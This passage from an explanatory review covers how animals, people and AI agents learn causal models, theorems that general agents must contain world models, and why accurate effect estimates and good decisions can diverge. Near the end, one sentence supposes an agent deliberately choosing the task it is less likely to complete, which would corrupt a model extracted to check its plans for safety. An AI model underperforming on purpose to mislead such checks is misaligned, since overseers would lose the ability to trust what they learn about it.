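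How an animal explores also affects how fast it learns later. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be, while others explored for as long but left the maze from any location. Once there was food, the first group learned fastest, but the second still learned faster than rats that had never explored. In a water maze, rats used to a platform in the wrong place were at first slower to find the right one than rats new to the pool, but quickly overtook them.

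Menezes and colleagues reproduced the main pattern of latent learning with a simulated agent that learned a successor representation. The agent explored for 50 trials without a reward, then for 50 trials with one. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than exploration that ended elsewhere, because the successor representation reflects the paths the agent took. This makes it a plausible account of latent learning, though an animal with a full map would also learn quickly once food appeared.

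Devaluation experiments change an existing goal. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then put half the rats off the lever food, and the other half off the free food, by pairing that food with illness. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it no longer produced food.

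Rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed less. Pressing had never brought them food they disliked, so their experience of pressing gave them no reason to stop. They must have remembered which food the lever produced. The control group rules out a general drop in activity caused by illness, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

With enough training under suitable conditions, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, which researchers interpret as a shift from planning to habit. The shift is more likely when pressing faster brings little extra food, as when food becomes available only after a random delay. It is less likely when food comes after a random number of presses, so that pressing faster brings more of it. The same rat can therefore use something like a causal model of the lever early in training and something like a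 stored policy later.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives few data points per animal, because an experimenter can put a rat off a food only a limited number of times. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests for planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a green stage 70 per cent of the time and a blue stage 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. At either stage, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning them.

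The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at the blue stage and wins. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner raises the value of the blue stage, say by 0.10. A leads there 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, so the value of A rises by 0.03 and that of B by 0.07. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B.

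Seventeen people played 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the second stage by the common or the rare route. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices. The median weights were 61 per cent for model-free learning and 39 per cent for planning, though a quarter of the people had a planning weight of at least 59 per cent.

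Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rises and falls with the difference between expected and actual reward. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that this signal reflected planned values as well as model-free ones, in proportions similar to those in people's choices. Many neuroscientists had attributed the signal to a separate model-free system, but the two strategies may be harder to separate in a brain than in a computer program.

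### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

Psychologists who use this task have to infer from people's choices what they have learned, and people who have learned different things can make the same choices. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated several strategies on the task. Choosing at random won on 50 per cent of trials. A planner won on 55.7 per cent and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, so the extra computation that planning requires brought no more reward.

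The same study also tested a simpler version with one option at each second stage, an 80 per cent chance of the common transition, and payout rates of 80 and 20 per cent that swap from time to time. A planner was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4 per cent. But two other learners also earn more than the simple one and look like planners in the usual analyses, although neither contains any estimate of where A leads. One is a model-free learner that treats the place and result of the last trial as part of its state. It can learn by trial and error the rule "after a win at green, choose A; after a win at blue, choose B". The other infers which second stage is currently paying better and makes a fixed choice for each case.

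Akam and colleagues consider such rules a particular risk with animals, which often train for a long time. People who have just had the task explained to them have had much less chance to learn these rules. An experimenter could also tell participants that A and B had swapped destinations. A planner would reverse its choices immediately, while someone following the rule would keep making the old choices until they had lost often enough to learn a new rule.

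A planner can also be mistaken for someone acting partly on habit. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports results that neither strategy could explain and concludes that the participants had misunderstood the task. When the researchers rewrote the instructions as a story about causes and effects in a physical system, the signs of model-free learning disappeared. In simulations, a planner with a mistaken model could look like a mixture of planner and habit. For instance, a person who thinks that symbol A is itself lucky will choose it again after a win, whichever stage the money came from.

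If that is right, the 61 per cent in the original experiment may partly measure confusion. The best reply is *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia, 2022), in which 67 healthy volunteers played the simplified task without being told how it worked. At first, they repeated choices that had led to a reward, regardless of the route. After three sessions of 300 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning.

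The researchers then explained the task to some of those who weren't planning. In the next session 21 of these 41 people planned, compared with 1 of 16 who had received no explanation. Three models of planners with mistaken beliefs fitted the earlier choices worse than the standard models did. People can be mistaken in other ways, so this doesn't completely rule out muddled planning. Both teams found that people are more likely to plan when they are told clearly what each action leads to. Without that explanation, most people in the second study seem to have learned little more than which choices were rewarded.

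Reaction times suggest that they had learned a bit more. Even in the first session, people pressed the second key faster after a common transition than after a rare one, in about 399 milliseconds compared with 514. They were prepared to respond at the likely stage, but there was no clear sign that they used this information in their choices. An agent can evidently learn a transition without using it to compare actions. People who did plan also won more often in this version. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that how much people plan depends on the demands of the environment, which would make sense if planning takes effort.

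### Seeking control

Tolman's rats learned the maze before there was any food in it, so something other than food must have made them explore. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, proposes that children, at least, find control itself rewarding. She borrows the idea of empowerment from research on artificial life. An agent with this motive seeks situations where varying its actions reliably varies what happens, whatever the results are worth. The measure is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome S′,

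I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H is uncertainty in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

If doctors treat a random half of severe cases, knowing who was treated provides about 0.07 bits of information about recovery in the first clinic and 0.71 bits in the second. A learner that wanted control would be far more interested in the second drug. It would be just as interested if the drug lowered the recovery rate from 95 to 5 per cent, because the measure doesn't depend on which outcome is better. Static on a television can fascinate an agent that seeks novelty, but it scores zero on this measure because nothing the agent does affects the pattern.

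Gopnik sees ordinary reinforcement learning as a narrow kind of causal learning, limited to an agent's own actions and the rewards that follow. It would be broader if the agent sought control instead of reward. An infant who finds that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to fetch a toy, even though nobody rewarded the discovery.

Her evidence includes experiments from the 1970s in which researchers connected a baby's foot to a mobile with a ribbon. Three-month-old babies learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar studies, babies varied their movements and kept making them even when they barely glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when their actions controlled the mobile, but not when it moved by itself.

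Toddlers also learn differently from actions and from events that happen on their own. In one experiment, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, and a light came on. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car into the block. Other children, who saw the car roll into the block on its own, looked towards the light in anticipation but did not push the car to make it come on. They did not treat the collision as something they could bring about, which children can do from correlations alone by about four.

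Gopnik goes further and argues that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if that model is only implicit. The first claim is hard to accept for causes that nobody can act on. Learning that the moon causes the tides gives us no control over them. She answers that the tides would change if somebody could move the moon, which is true, but a hypothetical intervention adds nothing to what the agent can do.

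The second half also needs qualifying. People who learn to control their diet may discover how it affects their hearts without discovering whether cholesterol plays any part. Mutual information between actions and outcomes can also come from a hidden common cause, so the agent has to vary its actions independently of the situation. If it does, the motive leads it to collect the right kind of data before it knows what its goals will be.

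### Trained agents in altered games

Programs that learn a single game for reward lack this preparation. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested such agents on altered Atari games. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a lower score proved little. Most of the changes in this study made them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. A few other changes, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels, should make almost no difference.

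The agents had each trained on 200 million frames of an original game. About 130 people provided a comparison. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. The results for 15 games, with one alteration each, were:

| | Result on the altered games |
|---|---|
| People | Improved on 13 games, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on one |
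| IMPALA, the most robust agent that learned from the screen image | Lost more than half its score on 10 games |
| Other agents that learned from the screen image | Larger losses |
| Agents using decision trees over a list of objects | Lost less than 30 per cent on 9 games |

The human figures probably overstate somewhat how well people cope with the changes. The players were still new to the games, so some of their improvement may come from practice, and they could adapt during their 15 minutes while the agents' policies stayed fixed. The agents also started from a high level, and over a larger set of alterations, IMPALA's average remained above that of expert human players. But these caveats don't explain why the agents have more trouble getting a chicken across a road when nothing on it is moving.

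In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, its height no longer indicated the ball's height. Pictures of which parts of the screen influence an agent would not have revealed this problem, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

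This resembles the case of the dashboard light that misled the imitating driver, except that the Pong agents learned from their own actions and from reward. Online learning can give an agent correct action values for the game it plays, but it doesn't favour relying on the ball over relying on the paddle as long as both work equally well.

Some of the losses might come from failures of recognition, since a network trained on one set of colours may not recognise objects in another. But although changes of colour hardly affected the agents that receive a list of objects, many changes to the rules of play still did, so recognising the objects correctly is evidently not enough to prevent the losses.

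Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents often choose "the right action for the wrong reasons". The experiments support this for the agents tested, each trained on one version of one game. The agents that learned from the screen image all learned a policy or action values directly, so the results don't show how an agent that plans with a learned world model would perform. Such an agent could recalculate after a change if its model was accurate for the situations the change created. However, MuZero's model was often inaccurate for situations outside its usual play.

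### Whether broader training helps

Training on many versions of a game ought to remove some of these shortcuts. If the opponent in Pong stood still in half the training games, an agent that watched the opponent's paddle would lose points and have to find a better cue. Varied training helps only with the cues it varies. In a game that generates endless new levels but always puts the prize at the right-hand end, an agent can do well by always running right. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned the wrong goal despite varied levels, and they regard randomised training as a partial defence.

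In the clinic examples, suppose we train an agent at many drug prices and include the price in its state. If it learns the best policy at every price, it will treat severe cases until the price of a dose reaches 0.30 of a recovery in the first clinic and 0.90 in the second. Those thresholds equal the effects of the two drugs, so the agent's policy now contains the effects that the original policies left out. More generally, a theorem shows that an agent that adapts well to enough different changes must have learned a causal model.

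Training at only a few prices reveals much less about the drug's effect. An agent trained only at prices of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would treat severe cases in the first clinic at 0 and 0.2 and wait at 0.4. These choices place the effect between 0.2 and 0.4, which is too wide a range to settle whether the agent should treat at 0.25 or 0.35. In the second clinic it would treat at all three prices, which shows only that the effect there is at least 0.4.

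## When a causal model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour

We can infer the size of a drug's effect from those price thresholds because we can compare an agent's choices under many conditions. Several researchers have tried to prove the more general claim that any agent that behaves well enough must contain a model of its environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. The theorem seemed to show that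 designers had to make a model, which they had treated as optional.

The proof in Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970) establishes much less than the title states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The "model" is just this rule from states to actions, and a rule that assigns the same action to every state also qualifies.

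Suppose a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees whenever its vent is open, but its temperature varies with the weather when the vent is shut. The best and simplest regulator keeps the vent open in sunshine, rain and snow. Someone who knew this policy would learn nothing from it about how much the weather affects the temperature when the vent is shut.

To learn more about an environment from an agent's behaviour, we have to observe the agent under more than one condition, by changing either the environment or the goal.

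### Adapting to changes in the environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. They represent each change as an intervention on one or more variables, such as fixing a value, shifting it by a constant amount or reversing the answer to a yes-or-no question. A change may also happen only with some probability. The agent knows what the change is but cannot practise under it.

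Suppose a hospital decides each afternoon whether to book an extra surgeon for the night. Booking earns 1 if the night is busy and loses 1 if it is quiet, and not booking earns 0. Ice on the roads may make the night busier, and nothing affects both the ice and the number of patients. The hospital has to decide before it knows whether the roads will be icy or how many patients will come. An observer who knows these rewards can work out how ice affects the number of patients just by watching the bookings.

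She tells the hospital that, with probability q, someone will ice the roads tonight. Otherwise, other hospitals will take all the patients, which guarantees a quiet night. If ice makes a night busy with probability p, the average reward for booking is

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

A hospital that chooses optimally starts booking when q rises above 1/(2p), so if it starts at 0.625, p must be 0.8. The observer then repeats the test with cleared roads and with the roads left alone. The hospital wouldn't normally book in these cases, so the observer makes the alternative a night certain to be busy. The hospital then stops booking when q rises above 1/(2(1 − p)).

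| Roads, with probability q | Otherwise | Hospital switches at | Chance of a busy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced | Quiet night | q = 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Cleared | Busy night | q = 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Left alone | Busy night | q = 0.833 | 0.4 |

Ice raises the chance of a busy night from 30 to 80 per cent, so it must be a cause of busy nights. Since 40 per cent of ordinary nights are busy, the fraction x of ordinary nights with ice satisfies 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.4, which gives x = 0.2. The observer now has the whole causal model. Ordinary records of ice and patients would not have been enough, because they would fit a model in which busy nights cause ice equally well.

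The general proof repeats this step for one variable after another, working backwards from the reward. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal policies under every such change determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the reward, including those the agent never sees. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

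If an agent is near-optimal, its behaviour is enough to recover an approximate causal model. If the hospital might accept an average loss of up to 0.05, it could start booking on icy nights anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, which puts p between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, though weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these changes. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, they showed that the method can recover a causal model from decisions.

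The theorem allows a decision to affect the reward directly, but not by changing something else in the environment. The hospital's booking meets this condition because it affects neither the roads nor the patients. Predictions and classifications are also covered, but the theorem excludes most of reinforcement learning and the clinic, where the drug works by changing the patient's health. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

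The agent must also cope with changes to every variable that matters. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If she can make good assessments after any such move, without practising on the new ward, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who can cope only with this one ward might have memorised a separate rule for it.

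The theorem also implies that no training method can guarantee good decisions after a change if the training data fit several causal models that call for different decisions after that change.

### Pursuing many goals

The later theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the third element, the model, from a policy and its goals.

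The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. An either-or goal consists of several lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is competent, its choice indicates which plan is more likely to work.

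An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best agent achieves a goal 90 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

The recycling robot can illustrate how choices reveal a probability. When it searches on a low battery, it runs flat half the time, and somebody then recharges it. Suppose an observer doesn't know P, the probability of running flat, but can give the robot any goal.

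1. She offers the robot two tasks, each of which involves searching on a low battery 25 times. The robot succeeds at one task if it runs flat at most k times, and at the other if it runs flat more than k times.
2. The robot's first action commits it to a task. Waiting selects "at most k" and recharging selects "more than k".
3. She repeats the offer for every k from 0 to 25. As k rises, "at most k" becomes easier and "more than k" becomes harder, so at some point an optimal robot switches.
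4. The switch comes at the median of the number of times the robot would run flat, which is always within 1 of the average, 25P. She divides the switching point by 25 to estimate P.

With P = 0.5, the robot has a 34.5 per cent chance of running flat at most 11 times, so it chooses "more than 11". At k = 12, both tasks have a 50 per cent chance of success, so it could choose either. At k = 13, it chooses "at most 13", which has a 65.5 per cent chance. The robot therefore switches at 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

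Each attempt adds two simple goals to the list, the search and its result, and the first action adds one more. The 25 attempts therefore make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The error of 0.02 in the example is well within it.

An agent with a higher failure rate may switch earlier or later. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch anywhere from 11 to 14, so the estimate would lie between 0.44 and 0.56. The bound rises to 0.14. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but at depth 501 the bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.1.

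The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. Suppose each search had a one in 50 chance of wrecking the robot's motor. The robot would then have a 60 per cent chance of completing 25 searches with its motor intact, and it would choose "at most k" for every k, just as it would if the motor never broke. Its choices at this depth would be the same for any probability of breakage below about 2.7 per cent, so it could be optimal at all these goals without knowing that the motor can break.

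An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. Asking about all 26 values of k for each probability would take 52,000 questions, though the observer could find each switching point in about five questions by repeatedly halving the range. The optimal policy for a single goal in such an environment carries only about 46 bits of information. A policy that takes the goal as an input can carry far more, because every new goal adds another choice.

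### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1 because n − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore examined agents whose goals all concern the next state, such as reaching one of a given set of states in one step. They proved that one can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from the behaviour of such an agent when it is optimal.

To choose well, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so any pattern of choices fits any value of P from 0 to 1.

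If we know that one action works better than the other, the agent's choices still show which one, as the clinics' policies did, but not how much better it is.

Yet the agent trained at many drug prices revealed the size of the effect, even though it made only one decision per patient. The prices provided a scale for measuring the effect, as does counting successes over 25 attempts. Immediate goals of the kind in this theorem provide no such scale. Recovering the size of an effect therefore depends on whether the goals make the agent compare a probability with something known, and goals that require looking far ahead are only one way to bring about that comparison.

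### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

| Maximum depth of goals | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
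|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, because agents with more experience did well on average.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and used them to plan. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model known to be there, not whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

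The procedure also seems to have recovered what the agents believed, including their mistakes. After 500 steps, asking about much longer goals hardly reduced the error, presumably because the agents' own estimates were inaccurate. This fits another result of Richens and colleagues, that when an agent pursues its goals competently according to a wrong model, the procedure recovers that model instead of the true one.

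### Average performance and random choices

The original proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and reasonably competent at every goal it covers. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random choices and requires only low average regret over the test goals.

The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet on one of two tasks. Suppose one task has an 80 per cent chance of success and the other 20 per cent, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its chance of success is 0.8 − 0.6w, so it loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible chance. If this loss is 3 per cent, the agent picks the worse task 4 per cent of the time. When the two tasks are almost equally likely to succeed, picking the worse one barely lowers the chance of success, so we can infer little from low regret about how often the agent does so. But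 this happens only for values of k near the median, which are a small share of all values of k when there are many attempts.

The observer therefore adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, instead of looking for a single switch. One version of Nayebi's bound on the average error is

2/√N + 1.33 × (average regret) + a term that shrinks like 1/N,

where N is the number of attempts. With 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.03, the first two terms come to 0.14. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, since a low average can conceal complete failure on a few transitions.

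*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices but still requires the agent to be competent at every goal. The agent's failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two tasks would succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about P. A deterministic agent can't choose at random, so its choices are informative even at δ = 0.9. The bound is also looser, at 0.18 instead of 0.1 for 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.

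Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A goal such as running flat exactly 12 times in 25 searches combines about 5.2 million possible sequences of results, while his goals combine only two, a run of successes or a run of failures.

Suppose that each search on a low battery had a 20 per cent chance of running the robot flat, and the robot could choose between running flat on the next search and getting through the next s searches without running flat. It would choose to get through seven searches, which has a 21 per cent chance, but would choose running flat over getting through eight, which has a 17 per cent chance. These two choices alone are enough to infer that P, the probability of running flat on a search, is between 0.188 and 0.203. For deterministic agents, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens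 and colleagues.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent only partly observes its environment. Cifuentes proves that his result for random choices still holds in that case, provided that the goals concern the environment's true state.

Surprisingly, the theorem applies even to an agent that sees nothing. A recycling robot without a battery gauge could move at random and would eventually make 25 searches on a low battery, whether it noticed or not. Nothing it did after the first action would affect its chance of success, so it would only have to know at the start whether running flat more than k times was likely. The theorem shows that a competent blind robot would need this knowledge, but not how it could acquire it.

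Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, since random movement would no longer be optimal. It also fails if the goals concern observations instead of true states. For instance, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

Nayebi studies goals that do concern observations. He gives the agent a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "give the drug for two days, and the fever will go", and the agent bets for or against that result. If its average regret is low, it must usually pick the more likely side when the odds are not close to even. But its bets may not be enough to work out the probabilities, because the agent should bet in favour whether the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent.

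Offering the agent a lottery as an alternative solves this problem. If the agent prefers betting on the drug to a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of winning, but prefers a 65 per cent lottery to the drug, it must put the drug's chance between those figures. With ten lotteries, from 5 to 95 per cent, an optimal agent's choices reveal each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that competent agents need memory. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms today but different histories, and the drug has a 90 per cent chance of working for one and a 10 per cent chance for the other. An agent that remembers nothing that distinguishes them has to bet the same way on both, so it will be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 90 per cent of the time.

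These results recover predictions about observations but not the transition function of the hidden states, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. If the agent's predictions follow linear rules as new observations arrive, lottery bets can also reveal those rules.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent chooses an action. To interpret them as effects, Nayebi assumes that choosing an action has at least approximately the same consequences as setting it from outside. Any difference between the two adds to the possible error.

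The difference is large when the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the action itself. A competent agent's choices would then reveal how often the closed box is full after each action, which is a correlation, not an effect of the action.

Even when the assumption holds, an optimal agent's choices generally do not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this with two models that give the same outcome probabilities for every action but disagree about what would have happened in a particular case, like the two models of the first clinic's severe patients. The exception is an environment without chance, where the transition function already gives the exact result of every action.

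Causal links between variables at the same moment can also stay hidden. Suppose the state includes the air pressure and a barometer's reading. An agent can predict what both will be after each of its actions without knowing which one causes the other. If none of its actions moves the needle directly, it can achieve every available goal without knowing this, but it would need to know it to adapt if somebody tampered with the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same.

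The theorems also don't establish that an agent uses the model that can be recovered from its behaviour. For the 52,000 questions about the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an agent could store the best first action for each question in a table, along with directions for reaching every state. It could then achieve the corresponding goals as reliably as the best planner without predicting a next state.

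The table would still encode the transition function, since the switching point for each transition gives its probability to within 0.04. The agent could save space by storing only the 2,000 switching points, which would be very close to an explicit model. This is a reason to expect agents with limited memory to store such information compactly, but it doesn't prove that they do or that they plan with it.

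In a neural network, the policy depends on the network's internal activity, so the information must be present there in some form, but the theorem doesn't show where. An agent can also know more than its behaviour reveals. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, the procedure may fail to recover the model, while examining the network directly might succeed.

### Whether general agents can do without a model

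Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that agents can behave intelligently by interacting with it directly, without internal representations.

The conclusion is right in that an agent competent at enough of these goals must have the information in the transition function, however its designers trained it. But "model-free" normally describes a training method, which the theorem doesn't rule out. If model-free training on many goals produced a general agent, the agent would contain an implicit model, and Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some model-free agents do. The theorem doesn't settle whether learning a model explicitly is quicker, which depends on data and computing power.

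The result is also compatible with part of Brooks's view. In the proof, the agent has to commit with its first action, before it can gather any evidence about the task. If the recycling robot could make a few hundred trial searches before choosing, it could estimate P from them and wouldn't need to know it in advance. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents will need to do some learning during use when an accurate model can't be learned beforehand.

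How far the theorem applies to real agents depends on how general they are. The proof needs competence at only a small set of the possible goals, but these are odd ones, such as a can-collecting robot running flat more than 12 times in 25 searches. A useful robot might collect cans, recharge and follow instructions well without being any good at these goals. Cifuentes's simpler goals and Nayebi's average regret make the requirement easier to meet, but neither result shows that competence at ordinary tasks is enough. The Atari agents that failed when their games became easier show that an agent can score highly on one task with very little of this competence.

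The theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent, whatever its design, can't reliably pursue long goals in a new situation if the relevant probabilities are impossible to learn. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans for safety. This would require a faster extraction procedure for large environments and an agent that tries to achieve whatever goal it receives. The extracted model would be wrong if the agent deliberately chose the task it was less likely to complete.

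## Why accurate effect estimates and good decisions can come apart

Someone who has extracted a model of an environment from an agent, or estimated one from data, still has to use it to choose actions. Those choices depend on only part of what the model predicts, so a less accurate model can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, draw this distinction for the choice between treating somebody and leaving them alone. Write τ(x) for the average effect of treatment on people with recorded characteristics x, and τ̂(x) for a model's estimate of it. The threshold c is the smallest effect that makes treatment worth its cost, so the best policy is to treat when τ(x) is above c. Someone who wants to know the effect tries to minimise the squared error,

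[τ̂(x) − τ(x)]².

Someone who has to make the decision tries to minimise the regret, which is

|τ(x) − c| if τ̂(x) and τ(x) are on opposite sides of c, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an advert raises the profit from one type of customer by 2. This effect is measured after the advert's cost, so the firm should show the advert if the effect is above 0. One model estimates the effect at +9 and another at −1. Their squared errors are 49 and 9, so the second model is more accurate. But a firm that used the second model would withhold the advert and forgo 2 per customer, while a firm that used the first would correctly show it.

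This can happen even without bad luck. Suppose the advert's effects on three equally large age groups are −1, +2 and +12, and a simple model can split customers only once by age, with one estimate for each side of the split.

| | True effect | Split between middle-aged and old | Split between young and middle-aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Middle-aged | +2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Old | +12 | 12 | 7 |
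| Average squared error | | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| Who gets the advert | | Everybody | Middle-aged and old |

The first split gives much more accurate estimates, but the firm then shows the advert to young customers and loses 1 on each of them. The second split gives badly wrong estimates for two of the three groups but leads to the best policy. The first model would need another split to improve, because its estimates are already the true averages for its two groups and more data would not help.

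### Choosing playlists for listeners

Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, tested whether this matters in practice at Spotify. The company had four algorithms for building playlists, one already in use and three new ones. In an experiment with 770 million observations, it picked the algorithm at random, using the existing one 86.68 per cent of the time and each new one 4.44 per cent. The researchers wanted to choose an algorithm for each listener to maximise the number of songs streamed. They knew the listener's country, device, subscription type, time since joining and which playlist they had opened.

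They trained decision trees, which sort people into groups by a series of questions, in three ways. One method predicted the number of streams under each algorithm, and another predicted the effect of switching from the existing algorithm to each new one. The third learned the assignment directly. It tried to guess which algorithm each listener had received, with a penalty for a wrong guess of

(songs streamed) / (probability of receiving that algorithm).

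A listener who streamed ten songs with a new algorithm therefore counts for 10/0.0444, or about 225, and one who streamed ten with the existing algorithm counts for about 12. Dividing this way corrects for how rarely the company used the new algorithms. Minimising the average penalty is then equivalent to minimising expected regret.

| What the trees learned to predict | Error in predicting streams | Error in predicting effects | Increase in streams |
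|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Effects | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Best algorithm | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

Each method was best at the task it was trained for. The trees that learned the assignment directly had the largest error in predicting effects, but they increased streams by over 28 per cent more than either alternative did. No single algorithm produced a significant increase when given to everybody.

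With unlimited data, all three methods should arrive at the same policy. The gap persisted with more than half a billion training observations, but these were spread across many kinds of listener. The five facts about a listener can combine in 10,944 ways, which leaves an average of about 70,000 observations per combination. Only about 3,100 of those involve any particular new algorithm, and differences of a few per cent are hard to detect in groups of that size.

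The advantage also depends on the learning method. In the preprint of the study, Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2020) found little difference between the methods when the trees used only two or three of the facts. When they used random forests, which average many trees and so are less affected by chance patterns in the data, learning the assignment directly no longer did significantly better than predicting streams. They recommend comparing the methods for each application.

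### When a biased estimate decides better

An estimate can miss the true effect because of bias or variance. It is biased if it would be wrong on average over many samples, and it has high variance if it changes a lot from one sample to the next. Suppose the true effect is 1, the decision threshold is 0, and estimates are normally distributed. An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 2 falls below zero, and so leads to the wrong decision, 31 per cent of the time. A biased estimate with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 does so only about 2 per cent of the time.

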